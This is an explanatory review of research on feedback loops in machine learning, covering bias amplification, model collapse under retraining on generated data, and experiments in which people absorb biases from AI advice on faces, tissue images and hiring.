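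A worse-calibrated model would have done better, even on a common measure of accuracy, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome (counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0). At the stable point, that average is 0.16. If the lender always predicted zero risk, 10% of borrowers would default and the average would be only 0.10. Each refit improves the model's fit to the latest defaults but doesn't account for how its new predictions will change later ones. Refitting also may never reach a stable point. If every extra percentage point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults, the predictions would keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted.

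Predictions can also prevent the outcome they forecast. Police in England and Wales estimate the chance of serious reoffending in domestic abuse cases. If a high estimate leads officers to protect the victim, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) develops methods to adjust for this problem. Even after the adjustment, officers predicted poorly, sometimes worse than chance. A model trained on the same cases would also be affected by this problem, because the records show what happened after the police had responded to the officers' estimates.

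### Recommender systems

A recommender system learns what people like from their responses to the items it chose to show them. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) simulated a system that showed users items it predicted they would find relevant, learned from their responses and repeated the process. The study measured the system's blind spot, the relevant items it gave less than a 50% chance of being relevant and so might never show. The blind spot contained 4% of relevant items in one simulation and 75% in another, which used a dataset of real ratings. Users' responses were simulated in both cases, and the results differ so much that it is difficult to draw a general estimate from either.

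In *Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems*, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2025) simulated a recommender and found that choices made in collecting data and designing the system influenced its results more than users' biases did. They describe their model as conceptual until they can calibrate it with a real retailer's records. They also assumed that attempts to reduce bias would improve recommendations, so their simulation cannot test whether such attempts work.

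Experiments with people show that popular items can become more popular because others chose them, but this effect can fade. In the Music Lab experiments of 2006, participants chose from 48 unfamiliar songs, and only some saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. Showing the download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, because songs that gained an early lead attracted more downloads. A later analysis found that songs people liked could recover from a poor start and that, as choices accumulated, popularity more closely matched the preferences of people who had not seen the counts.

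In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this experiment for 13 language models, with 168,480 simulated participants. Each participant saw 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. When the models saw earlier recommendation counts, their choices shifted away from those they made independently. The shift was about nine times as large as in the human data when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when they appeared in order of popularity. The comparison is approximate because the people had listened to music and the models had only read lyrics. The models also corrected errors less readily than people did. More capable models were generally less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when songs appeared in order of popularity.

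## Why do models exaggerate a skew, and what does retraining on their own output do?

A model's output can be more skewed than its training data even if the model is never retrained on that output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) explain this in *Data Feedback Loops* with pictures of female healthcare workers. Suppose 600 pictures show nurses and 300 show doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A well-fitted model gives each picture a two-thirds probability of "nurse", which is perfectly calibrated. But a program that assigns each picture only the most likely label will label all 900 women as nurses.

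The program could instead draw each label at random, with a two-thirds chance of "nurse". This method, called sampling, keeps the share of "nurse" labels at about two-thirds, but it is right for only 56% of the pictures (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with 67% for always answering "nurse". Developers who choose the more accurate method therefore get the more skewed output.

Most real pictures contain some useful information. If a legible badge identified the person's job in half of the pictures, the program would label those correctly and call everyone in the other half a nurse. It would then label 83% of people as nurses. How much the model exaggerates depends on how many cases it cannot tell apart, so the exaggeration is likely to be worst for people about whom the data contain little information.

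### Amplification in a single round

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this effect in a model that labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women appeared in 67% of the training pictures of cooking, but in 84% of the new pictures that the model labelled as cooking. For serving, the share of women rose from 60% to 88%. The average increase was much smaller, at 5 percentage points, or 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70% of the training pictures. Just under half of the 212 activities showed any amplification. In a second collection of pictures, which linked people to objects such as cutlery, the average increase was 3.6 points.

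This way of measuring amplification mixes two kinds of mistake. The share of women in "cooking" pictures goes up if the model mistakes a male cook for a woman, or a woman doing something else for a cook. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used a later measure that separates the two, and created artificial groups to control the skew exactly. They sorted the objects in standard image collections into two classes at random, then inverted the colours of some images. In one setting, they inverted 30% of the images in the first class and 70% in the second, so that 30% of the inverted images belonged to the first class. If the trained model puts only 25% of new inverted images in that class, it has amplified the skew by 5 percentage points.

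Inverting an image doesn't change the object it shows, but inversion is easy to detect, so a model can use it as a shortcut. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the training data had no skew, and either none or a slight reduction when inversion completely determined the class. At skews between these extremes, the models consistently amplified the skew. Small models amplified it strongly, probably because they could detect inversion more easily than recognise the objects. Amplification was lowest for models of intermediate capacity and rose again for larger ones, which could use inversion to make their predictions more confident.

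The amount of amplification also changed during training. At first, models amplified the skew heavily if the group was easier to recognise than the class, and reduced it if the class was easier. A developer can therefore change the amplification, even with the same dataset, by altering the model's size or the length of training. The setting that gave the highest accuracy was close to, but not the same as, the one that gave the least amplification. Models can also amplify errors in human judgements used as labels, as with a network that exaggerated people's slight error in judging faces.

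### A limit on amplification over many rounds

If people post a model's labels online and developers later collect them as training data, the exaggeration can build up. In Taori and Hashimoto's model of this loop, each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* examples labelled by the latest model. Developers then train a new model on all the data collected so far. Let *δ* be the largest average difference in skew between a model's output and its own training data. In the example above, *δ* is 33 points if the model always chooses "nurse" and close to zero if it samples.

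Suppose the pool of data is already *b* points more skewed than purely human labels would be. The next model's output is then at most *b* + *δ* points too skewed. The new human examples have no excess, so the new batch as a whole has an excess of at most *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*b* + *δ*). The pool stops getting worse when a new batch is no more skewed than the pool:

*b* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*b* + *δ*)

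The solution is *b* = *kδ*/*m*. A model trained on this pool adds at most *δ* more, so its total excess is at most *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

With 20% human data and a *δ* of 2 points, the pool's excess can reach 8 points and the model's 10. At that level, four-fifths of each new batch is 10 points too skewed and one-fifth has no excess, so the batch averages 8 points, the same as the pool. The model's limit is 4 points with 50% human data and 40 points with 5%. With no new human data, the formula gives no limit.

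Because old data stays in the pool, amplification approaches its limit slowly. After the pool grows from *n*₀ to *n* examples, the pool's excess in the 20% case is about 8 × (1 − (*n*/*n*₀)^(−0.2)) points. The pool must grow 32-fold before the model's excess rises from 2 points to 6.

The limit assumes that the model has no influence on the human data. If annotators see the model's suggestions, or have come to share its errors, their labels will have some of the same excess. If they absorb half of it in the 20% case, the human examples correct the pool only half as much, and the limit doubles from 10 points to 20. Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the pictures stay the same and only their labels change. The limit also requires *δ* to hold for every later pool, but researchers can usually measure it only for the first model.

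### Three experiments with the loop

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on an image classifier, an activity-labelling model and a language model. The classifier's training set began with 50,000 images, half of them dogs, and each round added 5,000 more images. After 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Its accuracy improved in both cases because it had more data.

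The classifier was stable even though it always chose the most likely label. One reason is that it was already accurate, so few images were ambiguous. Another is that a network trained until it reproduces its training labels can behave like a sampler on hard cases, as if it copied the label of the most similar training picture. That label would be "nurse" about two-thirds of the time. Researchers have observed this behaviour in image classifiers, but that it holds in general is still a conjecture.

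The second experiment used the photographs from Zhao and colleagues' study, and the loop was far less stable. In activities where women made up about 70% of the people in the data, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this share had reached 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. In activities with mostly men, the share labelled as men also rose. With a *δ* of 20 points, the formula allows an excess of 40 or even 100 points, so it sets no useful limit. Most of the amplification happened before the loop began, and the loop added 5 to 7 points, though the share could not have risen much further.

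In the third experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences, and its completions made up 80% of each new batch. One version sampled each word from the more likely options, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sentence. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the predicted limit, which shows that a *δ* measured on the first model can be too low for later ones.

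Toxic language stayed at 14.5% of completions with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, although 23% of the human text was toxic. A feedback loop can therefore move a model's output away from the human data in a direction many people would welcome.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Sampling preserves a skew only on average. Suppose each model learns from 1,000 examples produced by the previous model, and developers discard all earlier data. If the share of nurses starts at two-thirds, it will typically drift 15 percentage points up or down after 100 rounds, even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly.

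This random drift is most dangerous for rare cases. A case that makes up 1 in 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 1,000, while one that makes up 10% has practically no chance. Once a case is absent, the next model has no examples to learn it from and will never produce it again.

Measurements such as height or income lose their extremes in a similar way. A standard method of fitting a bell curve to 100 values underestimates the variance by 1% on average. If each new curve is fitted to 100 values drawn from the previous curve, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 37% of the original.

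Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of deterioration under the name model collapse. Besides chance, its causes include models that are too simple to represent the data and training that does not find the best fit, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-generated training data, reports that theoretical work shows collapse removes the rarest cases from a distribution instead of shrinking everything evenly. Researchers have observed deterioration in models that generate images, computer code and text.

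Collapse can therefore make unrepresentative data worse. The dialects, illnesses and kinds of people with the fewest examples are the most likely to disappear from the data, and an average measure of quality may hardly change when they do.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers usually keep their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that collapse is avoidable if generated data accumulates alongside the original data instead of replacing it.

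Suppose 100 real measurements have a standard deviation of 10, so their average typically differs from the true value by 1. A model generates 100 new values around that average with the same spread, and the process repeats. If each new set replaces the last, its average keeps the previous error and adds a new random error of the same typical size. Counting the real data as round 1, the typical error after *t* rounds is √*t*, or 10 after 100 rounds. If the new values are added to the old ones instead, the new error in round *t* is divided by *t* in the pooled average. The squared errors then add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65, so the typical error never exceeds about 1.28, however many rounds follow.

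*Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar contrast for linear regression, in which a model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The error grows without limit if new synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but collapse almost surely does not occur if the data accumulates. More complicated models need further conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the result of retraining also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the amount of data grows.

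Some of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data. In the example with averages, the pool contains 10,000 values after 100 rounds. If all of them were real, the typical error would be 0.1 instead of 1.28. Accumulation has kept the error from growing without limit, but the model has still collapsed by this definition.

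Accumulation also protects less against systematic error than against random error. If each model exaggerates a skew by *δ* and nobody adds new human data, then under Taori and Hashimoto's equations the excess skew in the pool can grow by about *δ* times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the pool grows. With a *δ* of 2 points, a pool that grows 100-fold can become about 9 points too skewed. This growth is slow, but keeping the original data does not stop it.

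New web data mixes human and generated material, and developers cannot reliably separate the two. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for data that follows a bell curve. They proved that if developers keep all earlier data and a fixed share, however small, of each new batch is real, the estimates eventually converge on the true values. This holds even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

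Convergence slows down when more than half of each batch is generated, and it can take a very long time. Below half, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data, so halving it takes four times as much data. At 80%, the same kind of calculation as in the skew example implies that halving the error takes about 32 times as much data. The proof also assumes models that make no systematic error beyond the small one in estimating variance.

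*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image-generating models trained in each round on a mixture of fresh real data and the current model's output. With only 10% fresh data, the generated distribution became more and more dispersed. This does not contradict Turgeman and Tirer's result, which depends on keeping the data from all earlier rounds.

By late 2026, the theoretical case for inevitable collapse was weak, and the leading generative models had kept improving while generated text spread across the web. Neither point shows whether retraining amplifies a particular skew, because a model can improve overall while its treatment of one group gets worse.

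### Gender gaps in a model trained on its own biographies

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) that biases compound from one generation of language models to the next. They cite studies in which newer models showed stronger stereotypes than older ones, but they did not test a feedback loop. Newer models also differ in size and training methods, so the comparison cannot show that training on earlier models' output made the stereotypes stronger.

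Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a more direct test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model (half a billion parameters). They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, replacing the previous round's text each time. The model either continued the opening words of a human-written biography (the "seeded" version) or wrote an entire biography after seeing three human-written examples (the "few-shot" version).

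To measure the gender gap, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They calculated the difference in its accuracy for men and women in each profession, then squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root to get a single figure. They also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they trained another copy repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

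| Rounds after first training | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text: gap | Human text: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
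| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

The gap widened in the seeded version but not with human text, which suggests that the generated text caused the widening. In the few-shot version, the gap widened for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting point. This was probably not a recovery, because by then the model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU and its accuracy in recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that is losing the ability to tell professions apart may also lose some of the differences between men and women.

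Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other damage becomes visible, and call this fairness collapse. Part of their evidence is that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded version while the gap widened. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text. Generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing, so the improvement does not show that the model still predicted human text well.

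The MMLU results only partly support the claim. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. In a variant that started each round from an earlier model instead of the latest one, the gap rose to 17.5 after one round with no loss on MMLU. After the first round, the main seeded version showed both kinds of damage together, and its MMLU score fell from 42 to 32. Most of that decline was not due to generated text, since the model trained on human biographies had lost nearly as much after four rounds.

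The change in the combined figure was also uneven across professions. Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared gaps between the start and round five of the seeded version. The model became much better at recognising male attorneys than female ones, and female nurses than male ones, as stereotypes would predict. Results for a single profession can be very noisy, though. For fashion models, the gap swung from 21 points in favour of women in round four to 24 in favour of men in round five. On other tests, one measure of gender stereotypes doubled over the five rounds, while another rose at first but ended slightly below its starting point.

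The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.9, which may have contributed to the amplification. This setting favors more likely words by raising the odds between any two choices to the power 1/0.9. If each model learned the odds in its training text exactly, odds of 2 to 1 would become 2.16 to 1 after one round and 3.2 to 1 after five, turning a share of 67% into 76%. Larger models might learn the human text more faithfully, but they would amplify a skew in the same way if developers generated their training text at this temperature and replaced the old text each round.

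### Drift between two models

A skew can also grow without retraining, when one model's output becomes another's input. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), one model described photographs of people in up to 60 words each, and an image generator drew a new picture from each description. The researchers compared the people in the new pictures with those in the originals after a single exchange.

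The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so the generator filled them in. The people it drew were generally younger, and more of them were women. In pictures of dancing and music, the share of women rose from 23% to 66%. Among happy faces in one collection, it rose from 59% to 92%, while the share of people who looked Asian fell from 16% to under 1%.

Some of these changes fit stereotypes, but others do not. Women's share of the sports pictures rose from 9% to 20%, although sport is stereotypically male. Women also became more common among faces showing every emotion in that collection, including anger. This suggests that the generator often drew a young woman when a description didn't specify the person's identity, whatever the emotion. Knowing the stereotypes in a model's training data would therefore not have been enough to predict the drift.

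The size of these shifts is uncertain. A model labelled the age, gender and ethnicity of the people in the new pictures, while the labels for the originals came from their datasets, so some of the apparent change could come from the difference in labelling. In smaller trials with repeated exchanges, successive pictures and descriptions soon became very similar, so most of the change seems to happen early. This would be expected if the first description leaves out the information about a person and the generator fills the gap with the same default each time.

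## Do people pick up the biases of the AI they work with?

Taori and Hashimoto's limit on amplification assumes that the model does not influence the data people supply. This assumption is doubtful when people work with the model every day. A radiologist who sees a model's suggestion on every scan, for example, may come to share its errors. Psychologists have run several experiments to test whether people pick up biases from models, mostly with simple tasks and participants recruited online.

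### A slight bias in judging faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports three main experiments and several smaller ones, with 1,401 participants in all. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy photograph in different proportions, so the researchers knew the right answers. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. That rate was highest in the first quarter of the trials, at 56.7%, and the bias shrank with practice.

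Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65.3% of them as more sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias. The exaggeration therefore came from learning people's answers, more than a third of which were wrong. A network that gives the most likely answer in every doubtful case turns a small majority into a larger one. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the skew in the training labels at 3 points and varied their accuracy.

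| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Labelled "more sad" | Network's answers "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with a 3-point skew | 50% | 53% | 100% |

With random labels, the network could do no better than give the slightly more common answer for every array.

Next, 50 new people worked with the network trained on human answers. They first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed 33% of the answers that differed from the network's. In a separate experiment without a partner, people changed 4% of their answers.

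People who changed their answer after seeing a different one from the network may have only been deferring to it, so the more important measure is their first answer, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array. "More sad" made up 56.3% of these first answers, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks of trials to 61.4% in the last. By then, people had moved about three-quarters of the way from their starting point to the network's 65%. They had begun to see new faces as the network classified them, rather than just accepting its answers.

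### AI partners and human partners

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. A second group of 50 studied the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged new arrays alone. They called 54.8% of the new arrays "more sad", which was not significantly more than the first group's 53.1%. Another 50 people then worked with the second group's answers. Their initial answers hardly changed, going from 50.6% "more sad" at the start to 51.5%.

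This comparison alone does not show that an AI influences people more than a person with the same bias would, because the network's answers were about 15 points too sad and the human partners' only about 5. Participants also knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. To separate these effects, the researchers misled two more groups about which kind of partner they had.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Answers changed after a disagreement |
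|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11% |

People's beliefs about their partner strongly affected whether they changed an answer. When they thought their partner was an AI, they changed their answer after about a third of disagreements, regardless of who or what had actually produced the partner's answers. The bias they learned depended more clearly on the partner's answers themselves, though it also built up faster when they believed those answers came from an AI.

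The network's greater influence may reflect its greater bias. People who believed they were working with an AI took on about 42% of the network's bias and 52% of the human partners' bias. Those who believed they were working with a person took on about 25% of the network's bias and 18% of the human partners'. These shares are rough, because each group had only 50 people and the human partners' bias was small, but they give little reason to think that people learn a bias more readily from a network than from equally biased humans. Glickman and Sharot argue that AI answers are also more consistent, which should make any bias in them easier to learn. Testing that would require human partners as biased as the network, who said "more sad" 65% of the time.

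### Accurate and biased advice

In the second experiment, the bias began with the program, as it might if a model had learned from unbalanced data. On each trial, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They did 30 trials with each of three simple programs. One was always right, one gave answers 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Before seeing the program's answer, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to put on the program's, so they could not copy it.

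When people worked alone, their estimates were 0.6 points too high on average. With the biased program, they were 2.7 points too high. With the accurate program they were 1.3 points too high and with the noisy one 1.2, neither significantly different from the starting level. So large errors shifted people's average judgement only if the errors pointed the same way. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased program for five blocks. Their bias rose by 5 points on average, and by about one further point with each block, but they took on only about a fifth of the program's bias, much less than with the faces.

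The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a longer follow-up, the error fell by 3.6 points. Learning from an AI can therefore make people more accurate as well as more biased.

At the end, participants rated how much each program had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the accurate program about a point more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had been equally influential, and concluded that people underestimated the biased program's effect. Their calculation had to put a change in bias and a change in accuracy on a common scale. One of their two methods divided by people's initial bias, which was close to zero on average, so its result is unstable. People may therefore have underestimated the biased program's influence by less than the calculation implies.

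### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

In an experiment, 100 participants looked at sets of six faces (a white man, an Asian man, a Black man, and a woman of each race) and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then saw 100 sets of three Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, each for a second and a half, while the other half saw abstract patterns. Afterwards, everyone repeated the first task. Among those who had seen the generated managers, the share of choices going to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the other group, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up experiment with small changes to the task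 gave a similar result.

Participants answered the question a second time just after watching a long series of faces that the researchers had told them were financial managers. They may have been repeating what they had seen, or guessing what the researchers wanted, without changing their minds about the profession. The experiment also had no group that saw real photographs with the same proportion of white men, so it cannot show that generated pictures influence people more than real ones do. It does show that briefly seeing a skewed set of pictures can shift people's choices, and image generators can produce such sets cheaply and in large numbers.

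### After the AI is switched off

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts, but Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens just after the AI's help ends. Participants played doctors detecting an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of them, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half it meant health. Each picture came with a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was right for 50 of the 60 pictures but wrong for the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

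People could see the right answer for themselves. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those working alone misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten pictures, and those with the AI misclassified 2.2. In the second, 199 people recruited online went on to classify 25 more pictures without help. On the kind of picture the AI got wrong, those who had used it made errors 35% of the time with its advice and 18% afterwards, compared with 5% to 6% for people who had never had its help.

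The bias persisted more strongly in the third experiment, with 197 people. Half of them started with the AI's advice. Their error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was switched off, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other half began alone, with an error rate of 7%. When they later received the AI's advice, their error rate also rose to 37%, although Vicente and Matute had expected the earlier practice to protect them.

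People may have made the later errors because they needed time to start paying attention again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. The second and third experiments included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind the AI had never classified. People who had used the AI classified more of these in the direction of its errors than people who hadn't, on average 2.9 of the five compared with 2.2 in one experiment, and 3.7 compared with 2.7 in the other. This fits a learned rule better than inattention alone.

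Many people followed the wrong advice even though they knew the AI made mistakes. They could know this without knowing which advice was wrong. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, as did 81% of all participants in the third experiment.

Vicente and Matute describe the effect as long-term, but their participants did the unassisted task in the same session as the assisted one, and in the later experiments a whole session took about 14 minutes. For evidence from real work, they cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which found that clinicians had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. It is still unclear whether a learned bias usually lasts for days or months, or fades once people get reliable feedback about their own mistakes.

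### Whether warnings help

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, repeated the tissue task but varied what they told participants about the AI. In the first experiment, they told one group that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. In the other two experiments, they gave some participants a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows the error rates for the kind of picture on which the AI was always wrong.

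| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

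Warned participants made fewer errors in every experiment, but the statistical support varies. In the first, the warned and unwarned groups no longer differed significantly once the AI was off. The result is clearest in the second, where participants who had read the warning made about half as many errors. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was advising people. Afterwards, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had AI help, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment alone does not establish a benefit.

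In the first experiment, the figures did not lead people to reject the AI's correct advice. The group given no figure made the most errors, even though it estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. So the 20% figure may have worked by prompting people to check the pictures themselves.

### Screening job applicants

Employers often rely on a person to check an AI's recommendations. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on hiring, tested whether such reviewers correct a racial skew in the AI's recommendations.

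The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, each completed up to four usable tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who left out the fifth applicant therefore had to choose both men from one group and only one from the other. Some participants chose applicants for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, and others for low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

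People did the first task without recommendations. In the others, a simulated AI recommended both groups equally, mostly one group, or only one group. The researchers based the rates for "mostly" on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The table compares how often the AI favoured white applicants with how often people chose two white applicants.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
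|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Mostly white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Mostly other applicants | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only other applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices followed the AI's recommendations whichever group it favoured, and differed significantly from them only when the AI recommended one group exclusively. According to the university, Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

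A simpler explanation for the apparent resistance is that the people who departed from extreme recommendations may have been people who would have ignored milder ones too. Suppose a fifth of participants ignored the AI and chose evenly, while the rest followed it. If the AI recommended only white applicants, participants would favour them 90% of the time instead of 100%, even if nobody had noticed a bias. If it favoured white applicants 74% of the time, participants would favour them about 69% of the time, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

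Following the AI also had no obvious downside, because the four main applicants were equally qualified and the recommendation served as a tie-breaker. The experiment does not show that people would choose a weaker applicant because an AI recommended him. The participants were not professional recruiters at work, although those with more hiring experience did not appear less affected. Still, employers often choose between similar applicants, and a consistent tie-breaker can considerably change the make-up of a workforce.

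Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task used here to measure how strongly people associate race with social status. Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices, by about 13% in some comparisons. The University of Washington reported this as a drop in bias, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores also did not help predict their choices. The evidence is too weak to rely on such training, but it justifies further tests.

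People who called the AI's recommendations unimportant sometimes still followed them. Wilson and colleagues found that when the AI was extremely biased, these people changed their choices by only 4% on average if the bias matched a common stereotype, but by 49% if it went against one. The analysis was exploratory, so this finding needs confirmation. One possible reason for the difference is that people are better at recognising a familiar prejudice than an unfamiliar one.

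### When people resist or correct the AI

Most participants in these experiments did not simply follow the AI's recommendations. In the faces experiment, they kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time when it differed from the network's. In the tissue task, they rejected an average of at least 60% of the wrong recommendations. Individual error rates varied so widely that some people must have followed nearly all the wrong advice while others followed almost none. An average increase in bias can therefore come from a minority of people who rely heavily on the AI.

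People sometimes rely less on an AI's recommendations when they notice that these are biased. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach that found this among 260 people choosing between applicants of German and Turkish origin. Results from other hiring studies are mixed on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal*, compared people's stereotyping with its earlier level and reported both outcomes.

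People can also resist AI too much. In some of the studies that Vicente and Matute review, people who saw an AI fail early on became reluctant to use it. Such people would have missed a chance to improve with the accurate program in the dots experiment. Reviewers should therefore be judged on whether they reject an AI's wrong answers and keep its right ones, not just on how often they overrule it.

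Collins argues in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that many experiments on human–AI interaction have too few participants to give reliable answers. He also says that fewer than 10% of the papers he had read came with open data. The main experiments here are better in some respects. Glickman and Sharot published their data, as did Wilson and colleagues, and Vicente and Matute registered most of their hypotheses in advance. But many of the groups had only 50 to 100 people, and most of the replications come from the original teams.

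### Does the loop close?

Glickman and Sharot tested one pass through what they call a feedback loop. A network learned from one group of people's answers, and a new group then learned from the network. They did not retrain the network on the new group's answers and repeat the process, which a full loop would require.

A rough calculation suggests that people's bias could then about double with each round. The network multiplied the skew in its training answers by about five, from 3 points to 15, and people took on about 42% of the network's bias. If both ratios stayed the same, each round would multiply people's bias by 5 × 0.42, or about 2.1, taking it from 3 points to 6 and then 13, until the network could not become any more skewed. If people took on only a fifth of the network's bias, as in the dots experiment, their own bias would stay about the same from round to round. If the training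 answers were accurate enough that the network didn't exaggerate their skew, the bias would fade, because people would still take on only part of it.

The ratios would probably not stay constant. People might stop trusting a network that nearly always gave the same answer, and their original bias in judging faces had disappeared with practice before they encountered the network. The calculation still shows that the loop grows only if the model exaggerates bias and people absorb much of the exaggeration.

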